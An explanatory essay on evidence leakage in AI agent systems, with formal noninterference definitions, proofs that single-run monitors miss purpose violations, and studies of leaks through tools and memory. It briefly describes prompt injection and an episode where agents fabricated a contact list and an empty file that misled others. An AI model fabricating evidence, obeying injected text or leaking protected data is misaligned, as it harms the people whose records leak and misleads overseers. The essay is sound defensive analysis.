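# Evidence leakage in AI agent systems and why test suites cannot prove its absence

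## What evidence leakage is

Evidence leakage is a failure in which an AI agent system lets information cross a boundary that its operators set. For example, a reply to one customer might include another customer's file, or an agent being tested might use the answer key. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out a task in several steps, such as searching files, running code and sending messages. Businesses already give agents work that involves confidential records, so they need a way to verify that the records stay within the boundaries they set. Computer scientists have studied how secret information moves through ordinary programs since the 1970s. Language models make the problem harder because they combine all the text they are given, and passing a set of tests proves less about leakage than one might hope.

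For example, a hypothetical insurer uses an agent to write letters to claimants. The agent may use the claim file, which holds the policy, the claimant's account of what happened and the receipts. The insurer also keeps a fraud score for each claim, a whole number from 1 to 64, which only its investigators may see. The agent must not use or reveal the score.

### The parts of an agent system

A language model on its own takes text in and puts text out. The text it can take in at one time is its context window. Everything that makes the model into an agent is ordinary software around it, the harness, which assembles the model's input, runs its tools and stores its memory. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe the result as a loop: the model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the outcome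 and goes round again. (They reserve "harness" for the software that runs the loop and call the tools and memory a "scaffold"; in the broad sense the harness is both.)

At the insurer, the loop might start when an employee types "write to the claimant about the burst pipe". The harness puts the insurer's standing instructions above that request and calls the model, which outputs a request to look up the claim. The harness runs the lookup, pastes the result into the context window and calls the model again. Memory consists of notes that the harness saves after one task and loads during a later one. Other agents may also take part. For example, a triage agent could sort incoming claims and pass each one to the letter writer. Reid and colleagues use a claims handoff like this to argue for forms with fixed fields (claim number, incident date, amount) over free paragraphs. A paragraph can contain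 anything, including a remark that the claim looks suspicious.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, compress all this into one line:

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, M_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the agent's action at step $t$, $f$ is the language model, $p$ is the user's prompt, $\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}$ is the record of actions and observations so far, and $M_t$ is the memory. The model draws its action from a probability distribution that anything to the right of the bar can shift. The expression has no term for who is allowed to know which information.

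It also leaves out decisions that the model does not make. In *EviCraft*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that play the video game Minecraft through ready-made commands. When an agent issues the usual command to mine diamond, a routine inside the tool searches the loaded part of the game world, picks a matching block and walks the character to it, even if the block is buried where the agent has never looked. The system can act on the block's coordinates without them ever appearing in the model's context window.

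So an examination for leaks should cover the whole system, and measurements support this. *AgentCIScope* (2026), a privacy evaluation with 936 tasks, compared harnesses while holding the model fixed. With Claude Opus 5, the Claude Code harness leaked less than OpenClaw, an open-source alternative. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw did better than OpenAI's own Agents SDK.

### Why the context window has no walls

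Before each call, the harness joins the instructions, the request, the claim file, the tool results and the memories into a single sequence, because the model can take input only in that form. The model splits the sequence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) explains that the model receives the trusted instruction text $s$ and the untrusted text $u$ joined end to end, and applies one embedding function to both. The word "approve" therefore gets the same embedding whether the insurer's lawyers or the claimant wrote it. After that step, the architecture provides no tag that separates trusted tokens from untrusted ones.

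Developers label the parts of a prompt with special markers that show where the system's instructions begin or where a tool result ends, but these markers are part of the same sequence as the text they label. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) used probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, to see which role a model assigns to a passage. Across four architectures, the style of the writing determined the role, and the markers gave no reliable internal boundary. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data inside a prompt.

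*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes an attempt to train models to respect boundaries between blocks of text in the context window. Its format gives every block a type and an identifier, and an execution block names the instruction to run and the data to run it on. Training aims to make the model treat everything in a data block as material to read, even if it is phrased as a command, and a block that nothing refers to should have no effect on the task. The insurer could, in principle, leave the fraud score in such an unreferenced block. But the score would still be in the window, and because the model only learns to ignore it, whether it influenced the letter would depend on how well the training worked.

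Reid and colleagues say leakage also occurs because most models learn from conversations with a single user, which give them little practice at keeping track of who may see which fact.

### Evidence, boundaries and leakage

*Evidence* is information that an agent system may draw on for a decision, together with where it came from. The definition includes origin because most rules about information depend on it. A rule about customers can't be applied to "balance 4,200" until someone records whose balance it is. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts user requests, retrieved documents, tool outputs, memory items and messages between agents as evidence, and separates evidence that supports a decision from execution that merely influences it. A false memory can cause an action without supporting it. Leakage depends on whether information influences a decision,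 not on whether it supports it. A high fraud score might be an excellent reason to ask the claimant more questions, but the letter writer is still not allowed to use it.

A *boundary* is a rule about which component, person or decision may receive or depend on which information. Siu and colleagues draw these rules as a graph, with an arrow from each source of information to every destination it may reach. Data crosses a boundary when it reaches a destination without an arrow from its source. In their example, a customer-service agent loads user A's account balance to answer A, then mentions the balance, which it may share with A but not B, in a reply to user B.

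Such rules depend on the system being able to tell the relevant things apart. A *semantic separation* is a distinction in meaning that a system must preserve, such as client A's data against client B's. Some distinctions are finer, and *Generated Context versus Governed State* (Pissarra and Souza, 2026) gives the example of a patient's allergies. "No allergies documented" may mean that nobody asked, "patient reports no allergies" is an answer, and "allergy testing negative" is a laboratory finding. A system that rewrites all three as "no known allergies" loses a difference that matters to the next prescription, and no later access rule can recover it.

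*Evidence leakage* is information crossing a boundary in violation of the boundary's rule, either by being disclosed or by influencing a decision. The definition includes influence to cover cases like the buried diamond, where information affects a decision without being disclosed. Yi and colleagues address that case by requiring an agent's decisions to follow the same probabilities in any two game worlds that have given it the same evidence. Their condition is a form of noninterference, the property that changing protected information changes nothing an unauthorised observer can see.

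Leakage is inward when evidence reaches an agent that should not have it. This harms the decision, which is then based on evidence that should not have influenced it, even if nobody outside learns anything. Leakage is outward when protected information gets out through what the agent says or does. The same fact can leak both ways, as the fraud score easily could. If the score is stored in the same database record as the claim file, a careless lookup returns both, and the next letter to the claimant may disclose the score.

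The rule determines whether the score has leaked when it enters the context window. The insurer forbids using or disclosing the score, so nothing has leaked if the agent would write exactly the same letter under all 64 scores. A stricter insurer could forbid the agent to receive the score at all, and then its arrival would be the breach. The stricter rule is easier to enforce, since ordinary software can keep a number out of the context window far more dependably than a model can ignore one.

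### Four boundaries

The most familiar boundary is between users. *Position* (2026), by Siu, He and colleagues, describes a hypothetical legal research agent that helps an attorney on Monday with a brief involving a sealed witness identity. On Friday, an attorney from a different case team asks about precedent, and the agent brings up the witness from memory. The agent had permission to store the name on Monday, and the leak looks like a helpful answer when Friday's session is viewed on its own.

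A boundary between roles can keep information from an agent even when that information is not secret from outsiders. In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) built a writing system in which one agent, the Corroborator, checks drafts against the sources, while another, the Critic, judges the argument without seeing them. The software gives the Critic no way to fetch the sources, so the separation does not depend on the Critic following an instruction. If the sources reached the Critic anyway, nothing confidential would be exposed, but the Critic's verdict would no longer be independent.

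When an examiner tests an agent, the protected information is whatever the examiner needs to score it. In EviCraft, the scorer receives the true state of the Minecraft world every 20 game ticks, including the position of everything the agent has yet to find. This data travels through a separate channel for which the agent has no credential. If the data reached the agent, the agent could walk straight to those positions, and the test would no longer measure how well it searches.

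A single patient's chart may contain both observed and simulated facts. Pissarra and Souza distinguish what the care process measured and recorded (observed), what a system concludes about the patient from those records (inferred), and what it projects under a hypothetical treatment (simulated). Suppose a doctor asks how a patient's kidneys would fare on another drug, and the system projects a level of creatinine, a standard measure of kidney function. The projection is useful for choosing a treatment, but if it is copied into the chart without a label, it will look like a blood test result. Their design therefore keeps simulations in quarantined branches whose values never re-enter the record or the system's beliefs about the patient. Every assertion is labeled with its origin, and anything computed from it inherits the limits of that origin, so that a prediction can never become an observation.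 The design is a specification supported by argument, and Pissarra and Souza, whose company sells infrastructure of this kind, claim no empirical result for it.

### Prompt injection, memorised data and fabrication

People often confuse leakage with prompt injection, in which an agent obeys untrusted text as though it were an instruction from someone entitled to give one. Both can happen at once. For example, an email that an agent is summarising may contain an order to send customer data elsewhere, and an agent that complies has been injected and has leaked. But an injected order to delete a file discloses nothing, and the insurer's agent can leak the fraud score without an attacker. Leakage depends on where information ends up, regardless of whose orders the agent follows. Even a perfect filter for hostile instructions would not stop the insurer's leak, because the fraud score is a number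 and contains no instructions to filter.

Memorised training data is text that a model absorbed during training and can sometimes reproduce. It is in the model's weights before the agent handles its first claim, so controlling what enters the context window cannot remove it. The fraud score, by contrast, arrives while the system is running, through a lookup that the insurer's engineers wrote and can change.

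Fabrication is the invention of facts. Reid and colleagues describe an episode in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Asked to look it up, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days searching for it. The invention exposed no protected information, since there was none. What followed does fall under evidence leakage, because once the agents treated the empty file as one that had been found, the system no longer separated observed facts from invented ones. In Waites's writing system, which ran on Claude 4.5 models, the checking agent classed 52% of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated, though this figure rests on one model's judgement of another's work.

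At the insurer, fabrication differs from leakage in that the output does not depend on the real score. If an agent that has never had access to the score writes that it is 41, it has made the number up. Nothing has leaked even if the number happens to be right, as it will one time in 64.

### Three letters about one claim

Suppose the burst pipe claim has a fraud score of 57. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that all 64 scores are equally likely beforehand and that the claim file contains no clue to the true one.

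In one version of the letter, the agent writes that the claim "has a fraud score of 57 out of 64", which gives the claimant the exact score. This is the kind of leak most people picture, and a program that searches outgoing letters for the number would have a fair chance of catching it.

In another version, the agent leaves the number out of the letter but writes that the claim "calls for unusual care". If it writes this only about high-scoring claims, the claimant can infer from the phrase that the score is high. Hints can also be less obvious. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that even when a model correctly refuses to reveal a secret in its context window, its harmless-looking outputs still carry some information about the secret's value.

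The last version is a polite request for the original receipts and some photographs of the damage. Insurers send such letters every day, and everything in this one is true. But suppose the agent asks for documents whenever the score is 33 or more and never otherwise. A claimant who knows this pattern can rule out 32 of the 64 possible scores if the request arrives and the other 32 if it doesn't, so leaving out the request reveals as much as making it.

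The agent might instead ask because the receipts are missing from the claim file, and it would have asked whatever the score was. The letter can be identical in this case, yet it leaks nothing. A reader can't tell the two cases apart from the letter alone, and would need to know what the agent would have written about the same claim with a different score.

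## What it means exactly for nothing to leak

Computer scientists have a precise way to ask what the agent would have written under a different score. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) describes a computer system as a machine that takes commands from several users, changes its internal state and shows each user some output. It calls one group of users noninterfering with another if the first group's commands have no effect on what the second group can see.

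Their formal test deletes commands. Take any sequence of commands $w$ and remove everything that group $G$ entered, which leaves a shorter sequence $p_G(w)$. If $\mathrm{out}_u(w)$ is what user $u$ sees after $w$, then $G$ does not interfere with $u$ when, for every $w$,

$$\mathrm{out}_u(w) = \mathrm{out}_u(p_G(w))$$

At the insurer, $G$ is the investigators, who enter the fraud scores, and $u$ is the claimant. If we delete the investigators' entries, the claimant must still receive the same letter.

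Later authors usually compare two complete runs instead. For a machine without randomness this comes to the same thing. If two histories differ only in what the investigators entered, deleting those entries turns both into the same shorter history. The claimant's output after each must equal the output after that shorter history, so the two outputs must equal each other. In this form, noninterference requires any two runs that agree on the permitted inputs to agree on everything the unauthorised observer sees. Write $x$ for the permitted inputs (the employee's request and the claim file), $s$ for the score, and $O(x,s)$ for everything the claimant sees:

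$$O(x,s) = O(x,s') \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and all } s, s' \in \{1,\dots,64\}$$

The burst pipe claim with scores of 20 and 50 gives one pair to compare. If the agent asks for documents whenever the score is 33 or more, $O(x,50)$ contains the request and $O(x,20)$ doesn't, so noninterference fails. If the agent asks because the receipts are missing, both letters contain the request and this pair agrees. One matching pair doesn't establish noninterference, which requires every pair to agree. Even in the leaking system, scores of 20 and 30 produce the same letter because both are below 33.

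What the formula guarantees depends on what we include in $O$ and $x$. Goguen and Meseguer assumed that the output function covers everything the system gives a user, and they left out whatever users learn by other routes. If $O$ contains only the text of the letter, a system can satisfy the formula and still reveal the score through how long the letter takes to arrive. They also left out what people can infer from information they are entitled to have. A claimant who has reported three burst pipes in a year might guess that the score is high. Noninterference allows this, because it guarantees only that the letter adds nothing to what a reader could work out from the permitted inputs.

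### Why a violation takes two runs

As the request for receipts showed, a leaking system and a safe one can send the same letter. A log of that run's inputs and tool calls doesn't help tell them apart, because either system could have produced it.

A trace is the sequence of states that a system passes through in one run. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) define a *trace property* as a set of acceptable traces, which a system satisfies if all of its traces are in the set. One of their examples is the rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. You can check a run against this rule without knowing anything about other runs.

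If the average response time over all runs must be at most one second, whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. Clarkson and Schneider call such requirements *hyperproperties*. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, so it classifies whole systems as acceptable or unacceptable. If $T$ is the set of all traces a system can produce, the system satisfies a trace property $P$ when $T \subseteq P$, and a hyperproperty $\mathbf{H}$ when $T \in \mathbf{H}$. Noninterference is a hyperproperty because the letter written under a score of 50 is acceptable only if the letters written under the other 63 scores match it.

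A trace property is a safety property if every violation involves a "bad thing" that an observer can detect in finite time and that nothing later can undo. Clarkson and Schneider extend this to several runs. In a *k-safety* hyperproperty, the bad thing is a set of at most $k$ finite traces. For example, suppose a system splits a secret into $k$ shares that can be combined to rebuild it. Each run might output only one share, which is harmless by itself, but $k$ runs together could reveal the secret.

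For a system without randomness, noninterference is a *2-safety* property, which means that two runs are enough to show a leak if they have the same permitted inputs but different observations. One run can't show a leak, because setting $s' = s$ turns the formula into $O(x,s) = O(x,s)$, which is true of every system.

Clarkson and Schneider also prove that checking a 2-safety hyperproperty of a system is equivalent to checking an ordinary safety property of two copies running side by side. Tools built to check single runs can therefore help if they are applied to the two copies together.

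The insurer could search its old logs for a witness using a tool like the one Waga and André (2025) present in *Hyper pattern matching*. One of their patterns matches two executions that start from the same public value, take the same actions and end with different public values. On several two-run patterns, the tool handled logs thousands of entries long within a minute. But the insurer's logs would contain few usable pairs, because two real claims almost never have identical files. Someone has to produce the second run on purpose, as a paired-run test does.

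### Agents that choose their words at random

A language model samples its words, so the insurer's agent may write two different letters about the same claim with the same score. If the letters for scores of 20 and 50 differ, that could be due to chance, and almost any agent would fail a definition that requires equal outputs.

*Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (Macedo and Pacheco, 2025) shows the problem in a small model of a conference's reviewing system. A reviewer may see the reviews and decisions for their own articles and nothing about the others. When the editor always followed the most favourable review, an automatic check of all cases with up to three reviewers and three articles found no violation. Macedo and Pacheco then let the editor pick any of the recommendations submitted for the article, and noninterference failed because the same reviews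 could now lead to different decisions, even though the editor used no secret information.

They therefore also use a relaxed version, *generalised noninterference*. For any two runs, there must be a possible third run that combines what the observer saw in the first with the secret inputs of the second. At the insurer, any letter the claimant might receive must be possible under every score. The arbitrary editor meets this condition, but an editor who also looks at the reviews of other articles does not.

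But requiring only that a letter be *possible* is too weak for a language model. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is. If the system picks each option a third of the time and the secret is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the output matches the secret two times in three, so an observer who sees a 1 has good reason to guess that the secret is 1. An agent that asks for documents *more often* when the score is high leaks the score in the same way.

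What we need is equal probabilities. Clarkson and Schneider formulate this as *probabilistic noninterference*: any two starting states that look the same to the observer must give every visible sequence of events the same probability. For the letter agent,

$$\Pr[O = o \mid x, s] = \Pr[O = o \mid x, s'] \quad \text{for all } o, x, s, s'$$

The agent can ask for documents in 30% of its letters about the burst pipe without leaking, as long as the rate is 30% at each of the 64 scores. If the rate is 30% at a score of 20 and 31% at a score of 50, the agent leaks slightly.

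$o$ has to cover the whole correspondence, since checking each letter separately can miss a leak. For example, the agent could open its first letter with "Dear" or "Hello" at random, then repeat that greeting in its second letter if the score is high and switch if it is low. Each letter would open with "Dear" half the time whatever the score, but someone with both letters could compare the greetings and tell whether the score is high.

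### Runs that never finish

Many definitions of noninterference are *termination-insensitive*. They require two runs with the same permitted inputs to produce the same visible results only if both runs finish. Suppose the letter agent gets stuck repeating the same lookup whenever the score is 33 or more, and otherwise sends a standard letter. Every finished run sends that letter, so the agent satisfies the definition. But a claimant who knows about the fault and receives no letter can infer that the score is high.

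The *termination-sensitive* version closes this gap by also requiring that either both runs finish or neither does. It is harder to work with, and Birgisson and Sabelfeld, in *Multi-run security*, describe its enforcement as typically over-restrictive. They also warn that under the weaker version, an attacker who can rerun a program with new input can learn an entire secret. Whether a run finishes gives at most one yes-or-no answer, but six such answers are enough to identify one score among 64.

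Two finished runs with different results prove a violation. But Clarkson and Schneider point out that when one run finishes and its partner never does, no finite observation can prove a violation, since the unfinished run might still finish with the same result. A harness can avoid this problem by stopping any run that hasn't finished after, say, ten minutes and sending a notice that the request failed. That notice is then an output and belongs in $O$.

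### What a monitor can check one run at a time

Agent developers commonly install a guard that checks each tool call and allows or blocks it. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) observed in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* that conventional access control does not directly enforce rules about information flow. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) apply information-flow theory to agents in *Local Allow, Global Deny* and work out which rules such a guard can enforce. They divide what a user authorises into five parts, illustrated here with the insurer.

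| Part of the policy | What it could mean at the insurer | Can one run reveal a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The agent does only what the employee's task requires | Yes |
| Provenance | Text from an untrusted source does not end up in a letter | Yes |
| Consent | The agent shares no more than the claimant agreed to, in each message and in total | Yes |
| Delegation | The agent uses borrowed authority only after a fresh check | Yes |
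| Purpose | What the agent discloses depends only on information its purpose entitles it to use | No |

(Provenance also has a version that compares runs, but a guard can enforce it conservatively by following labelled data through a single run, at the cost of some false alarms.)

Permitted actions can add up to a violation even within a single run. Pandey and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, a calendar task with a limit on how much it could disclose in total. It went over the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although each action was permitted. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose only reduced this to 20 of 60. A guard that kept a running total eliminated the violations and blocked none of the harmless control runs. Another model, Gemma-4, never went over the limit, even though the per-action guard would not reliably have stopped it.

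A running total does not help enforce the purpose rule. Their main example is an assistant that may tell colleagues when its user is free but must not let the reason for a busy slot affect what it offers. It reads the calendar, works out the free slots and proposes one. In one run, the busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, it is a confidential job interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Both slots are free in both runs, so there is no reason for a guard to block either offer. Only comparing the runs shows that the hidden reason may have affected the choice.

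Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor which examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of the purpose rule, however intelligent the monitor is. A single run is always consistent with itself, so on its own it satisfies the rule. Any alarm about a single run would therefore be false, so the monitor can never raise one.

The proof relies on a strict definition of a false alarm. Suppose a guard blocks a letter that contains "fraud score of 57 out of 64". This counts as a false alarm because a system that printed 57 in every letter, whatever the real score, would leak nothing. The insurer would still be glad to have that guard. The theorem matters much more for ordinary letters, such as the request for receipts, where blocking everything suspicious would block most of the agent's work.

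The theorem also requires the agent to have some freedom in what it writes. If the permitted inputs completely determine the letter, as with a form that the harness fills in, two runs with the same permitted inputs cannot differ, so there is nothing to detect. Pandey and colleagues show that the purpose rule requires comparing runs exactly when two runs could agree on everything authorised and still disclose different things. An agent that writes its own letters nearly always has that freedom.

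This leaves a designer who wants to detect such leaks with three options: accept false alarms, audit the agent offline with many runs, or compare runs during operation. If the agent samples its words, comparing runs gives only statistical evidence, because any finite set of runs could have come from a safe agent or from one that leaks very slightly. Generalised noninterference is also hard to monitor because it requires some third run to exist, and a run that hasn't been observed yet might still appear later. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) addresses this by giving the monitor a function that constructs the runs it needs for comparison, so it doesn't have to wait for the system to produce them.

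Pandey and colleagues surveyed six existing guard designs, and none of them compares runs. The strongest two, Fides and SAFEFLOW, covered seven of the eight kinds of violation in the survey's classification, all but the one that requires comparing runs. Pandey and colleagues judged this from the published designs and did not run the guards.

Nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the calendar example action by action, in ten variants with three repetitions each. Eight never blocked anything. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked an action in 3 of 30 cases, compared with 1 of 30 for a harmless control. When shown both runs together, eight models flagged the problem every time, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17 of 30 cases. The low blocking rates in the first test were roughly inevitable, since a judge can't detect a difference from a run it isn't shown.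 The paired test is more informative, but the reported counts don't include how often the models flagged a harmless pair, so we can't tell how reliable they would be as auditors.

An offline audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6 found no purpose violation in 80 scheduling episodes, which puts the rate below about 3.7% with 95% confidence. An earlier analysis had reported a leak, but both conditions offered identical slots, and the signal came from counting one word in messages whose phrasing happened to differ. Pandey and colleagues dismissed the difference because their rule compares only the slots offered, any reason given, the level of detail and the recipient. I would be more cautious, because if the wording really did vary with the hidden reason, a colleague reading the message could in principle pick up the same signal, and strict noninterference would count it as a leak.

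### Is noninterference too strict?

A useful agent often has to reveal something that depends on protected information. For example, a calendar assistant that proposes a sensible meeting time reveals that its user is free then. If the whole calendar is protected, strict noninterference requires the assistant to behave the same way whatever the calendar contains, which makes it useless for scheduling.

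Suppose a regulator requires the insurer to tell claimants when investigators take over a claim, and investigators take over every claim with a score of 49 or more. The notice depends on the score, so it violates noninterference, but the insurer has to send it.

The answer is to write the permitted release into the definition. Let $D(s)$ be the part of the secret that the rule allows out, here simply whether the score is at least 49. Two runs then have to match only if they agree on that part as well:

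$$\text{if } D(s) = D(s'), \text{ then } \Pr[O = o \mid x, s] = \Pr[O = o \mid x, s'] \quad \text{for all } o, x$$

Letters for scores of 20 and 50 may now differ, because only one of the claims is under investigation. Each possible letter must still be as likely for a score of 50 as for 60, and as likely for 20 as for 48. A claimant who receives the notice learns only that the score is one of the top 16. Researchers call such a deliberate release declassification, and the purpose rule of Pandey and colleagues already includes it. For the calendar assistant, $D$ is whether each slot is free.

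Someone has to choose $D$, and Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that this can take substantial human judgement. A careless choice can make the definition trivial. If $D(s)$ is the score itself, the condition applies only when $s = s'$, so every system satisfies it, including one that prints the score at the top of each letter.

Once the insurer has settled on $D$, it may not need to monitor the agent for this leak. The harness can compare the score with 49 and give the agent only the yes-or-no result. If nothing else the claimant can observe depends on the score, the letters satisfy the weaker property by construction. Pandey and colleagues recommend the same approach, generating each disclosure from the authorised information alone. However, the agent loses any legitimate help the rest of the protected information would have given it.

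## How evidence the agent should not have reaches it

Replacing the fraud score with a yes-or-no answer only works if the score has no other way into the system. Yi and colleagues, who studied the Minecraft agents that walk to ore they have never seen, distinguish three *read sites* where facts can enter. The harness can push facts into the model's input without a request. The model can query for facts. A tool can read facts while carrying out an action, then act on them or include them in its result.

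At the insurer, the harness puts the claim file into the prompt, and the agent queries a database for the policy. Suppose the agent also has a tool for sending letters, which engineers built for the investigators. The tool loads the full claim record, including the fraud score, and encloses a checklist of required documents if the score is 33 or more. The agent only writes the letter and calls the tool. The score never appears in the prompt or in a query result, but it determines whether the claimant receives the checklist.

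### Evidence closure

Yi and colleagues call an agent system *evidence-closed* if its decisions depend on the world only through the evidence it holds, which is the condition from the first section. "Decisions" here covers what the harness shows the model, how the system answers each query, which targets and routes a tool chooses, and what the tool reports back.

They define the evidence by a rule $\rho$ that admits facts one event at a time:

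$$K_t = \mathcal{U}_\rho(K_{t-1}, \xi_t)$$

$K_t$ is the set of facts on record at time $t$, $\xi_t$ is the latest event, such as a block coming into view, and $\mathcal{U}_\rho$ updates the record according to the rule. Each location in the game is recorded as a particular block, as air or as unknown, so a route-planning tool can't treat a missing record as empty space. The system's evidence consists of these records over time, the agent's own state (its position, health and inventory) and any screenshots it has requested.

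Closure restricts decisions but doesn't change the game's physics. The character can still step into lava it hasn't seen and burn, but a tool may not steer the character around the lava until the system has evidence that the lava is there.

Whether a tool leaks evidence depends on the rule for what the agent may know, and Yi and colleagues compare two such rules. Under the *perception-grounded* rule, the agent may know about a block only if it is in the character's line of sight within 64 blocks, or if the character has touched or changed it. Under the *loaded-state* rule, the agent may know about every block that the server has sent to the game client, however deep it lies. Standard Minecraft tools read this loaded data. A tool that leads the character straight to a buried diamond therefore follows the loaded-state rule but violates the perception-grounded one.

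Yi and colleagues also read the published code of five agents that rely on such tools, without running it. In three, the harness pushes only things the agent could perceive into the model's input, and one of these, MP5, also limits the answers to queries. None of the five limits what its tools search.

### What the tools contributed

Yi and colleagues measured how much this matters by giving six language models the same harness, tools and instructions and varying only the rule. Each model played ten worlds five times under each rule. In the main task, a run lasts an hour of game time and earns up to 300 points for progress through 22 milestones, from collecting a log to opening a portal near the end of the game. Diamonds come midway through the milestones. They are rare and deep, so an agent limited to its own perception has to dig for them.

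Three mid-sized models (DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash) reached the diamond in 32% to 40% of runs under the perception-grounded rule and in 76% to 94% under the loaded-state rule, which gave them access to hidden blocks. The strongest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached it in 72% of runs under the perception-grounded rule. The choice of rule mattered more than the choice of model, because every mid-sized model with access to hidden blocks outscored the strongest model without it.

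Yi and colleagues located the leak in a further experiment on two of the models. They let only the tools read the loaded data and kept the pushed observations and the queries perception-grounded.

| What could read hidden blocks | DeepSeek v4.1 Flash: score | Runs reaching diamond | GLM 5.3 Flash: score | Runs reaching diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 139.6 | 32% | 136.4 | 32% |
| Tools only | 165.6 | 80% | 168.0 | 88% |
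| Everything | 176.8 | 90% | 168.6 | 76% |

For DeepSeek, full access to the loaded data added 37.2 points, and access through the tools alone added 26.0, or 70% as much. For GLM, the tools alone added 98% as much as full access. These percentages are quite uncertain because there were only ten worlds, and the 95% intervals are 48% to 92% for DeepSeek and 81% to 121% for GLM. GLM's 98% also averages uneven results. GLM found diamonds more often with the tools alone than with full access, but it reached the next stage, obsidian, less often (26% of runs against 38%).

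Checking the prompt misses most of the leak. In the tools-only runs, neither the observations the harness sent to the model nor the results of the model's own queries ever contained a hidden fact. The system still kept most of its unfair advantage, and an inspector who examined both sources would have approved it.

Reading the tool results as well would have helped only a little. One of the tools digs a tunnel until it finds a given type of block. In 737 of DeepSeek's 851 calls to it, the tool returned a target's coordinates before breaking any block. Those coordinates entered the context window, but they look like any others, so an inspector would need a record of what the agent had seen to know that it had not seen this block. Yi and colleagues then restricted the tool's lookup to blocks on the agent's record, but DeepSeek still recovered 48% of the gap through other reads inside the tools.

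Hidden information appears to explain most of the gap. The two rules also differ in range and in how long the system remembers a block, but removing only the line-of-sight test closed 93% of the gap for DeepSeek and 96% for GLM. Yi and colleagues also split the task into separate stages and ran DeepSeek on each. In the stages with nothing hidden to find, it succeeded in 148 of 150 attempts under the perception-grounded rule and 149 of 150 under the loaded-state rule. In the stages that required finding iron, diamonds, obsidian, a fortress or a portal, it succeeded in 41 of 150 attempts under the perception-grounded rule and 125 of 150 under the loaded-state rule. The search was hard but feasible under the perception-grounded rule. Human volunteers working from the same records completed the diamond stage in 22 of 30 attempts, compared with 11 of 30 for the model.

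The percentages describe one game and one set of tools, so the share that leaks through tools at an insurer could be much larger or smaller. The mechanism should apply elsewhere, because any tool with wider access than the agent can bring protected facts into the agent's decisions.

Yi and colleagues enforced the rule in the software beneath the agent. A separate program holds the game world and the record $K_t$, and every tool runs inside that program and picks its targets from the record. The agent connects through a protocol that has no command for reading anything else. They argue that any agent confined to such a protocol is evidence-closed, whatever its prompts or code, provided that each call is closed and the agent starts with no information about the particular world. They checked the calls with pairs of worlds that differed only in a hidden fact. The insurer could do the same by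 giving its letter-sending tool a copy of the claim record without the score, instead of a login to the full database.

### Retrieval and long-term memory

Many agents search a store of documents or past notes and place the best matches in the context window, a technique called retrieval. The harness may run the search before every model call (a push), or the model may trigger it (a query). Either way, the search usually ranks texts by their relevance to the task, regardless of whether the agent is allowed to see them. An investigator's note about the burst pipe claim is highly relevant to a letter about that claim, so improving the search makes it more likely to return the note.

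Memory can also carry a fact into a conversation with different people, as it did with the legal research agent's sealed witness. *Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) addresses this problem in personal agents, which serve one owner but also talk to other people on the owner's behalf. Liu proposes recording who was present when the agent learned each fact and checking that list before the fact enters a prompt.

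Let $\mathrm{Aud}(F)$ be the audience of a stored fact $F$, meaning everyone in the conversation where the agent recorded it, and let $V(C)$ be everyone in the current conversation $C$. The harness may add $F$ to the prompt only if

$$V(C) \subseteq \mathrm{Aud}(F)$$

The harness includes a fact in the prompt only if everyone present now was also present when the agent learned it. Suppose a claims manager at the insurer has such an agent, and an investigator mentions a fraud score of 57 to the manager and the agent. The fact's audience is the manager and the investigator. If the manager later brings the agent into a conversation with a clerk, the harness leaves the score out of the prompt because the clerk wasn't there when it was mentioned. A fact from a meeting of all three could come up again when the manager and the clerk talk to the agent without the investigator, since both of them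 heard it.

A tag with a single user's name couldn't record these distinctions. The clerk takes part in both private and group conversations, and a tag with the clerk's name doesn't show which conversation a fact came from. Filtering the agent's answers afterwards is also too late by Liu's standard, because the model has already read the fact.

If the harness can't establish who is in the conversation, it assumes that anyone might be and admits only public facts. The audience of a stored item depends on where the item came from, regardless of what its text says. An outsider who plants a false note in one conversation therefore can't spread it to people outside that conversation, although the note can still mislead the people inside it, including the owner.

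The audience rule must cover every route from storage to the prompt. Liu's system stores recent messages in a buffer, long-term summaries in a set, and people and things in a graph with the relations between them. It applies the rule while searching the long-term summaries, so the results contain only permitted items. It searches the graph first and then discards what it can't authorise. That order can matter under strict noninterference. If a store fetched the ten best matches and then removed two forbidden ones, the number of results in the prompt would depend on hidden items. A direct lookup in Liu's system returns "not found" both for an entry that doesn't exist and for one the reader may not see, so the response doesn't reveal whether a hidden entry exists. The graph also contains summaries that may mix facts from several audiences. The system can't check these fact by fact, so it withholds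 them from everyone but the owner.

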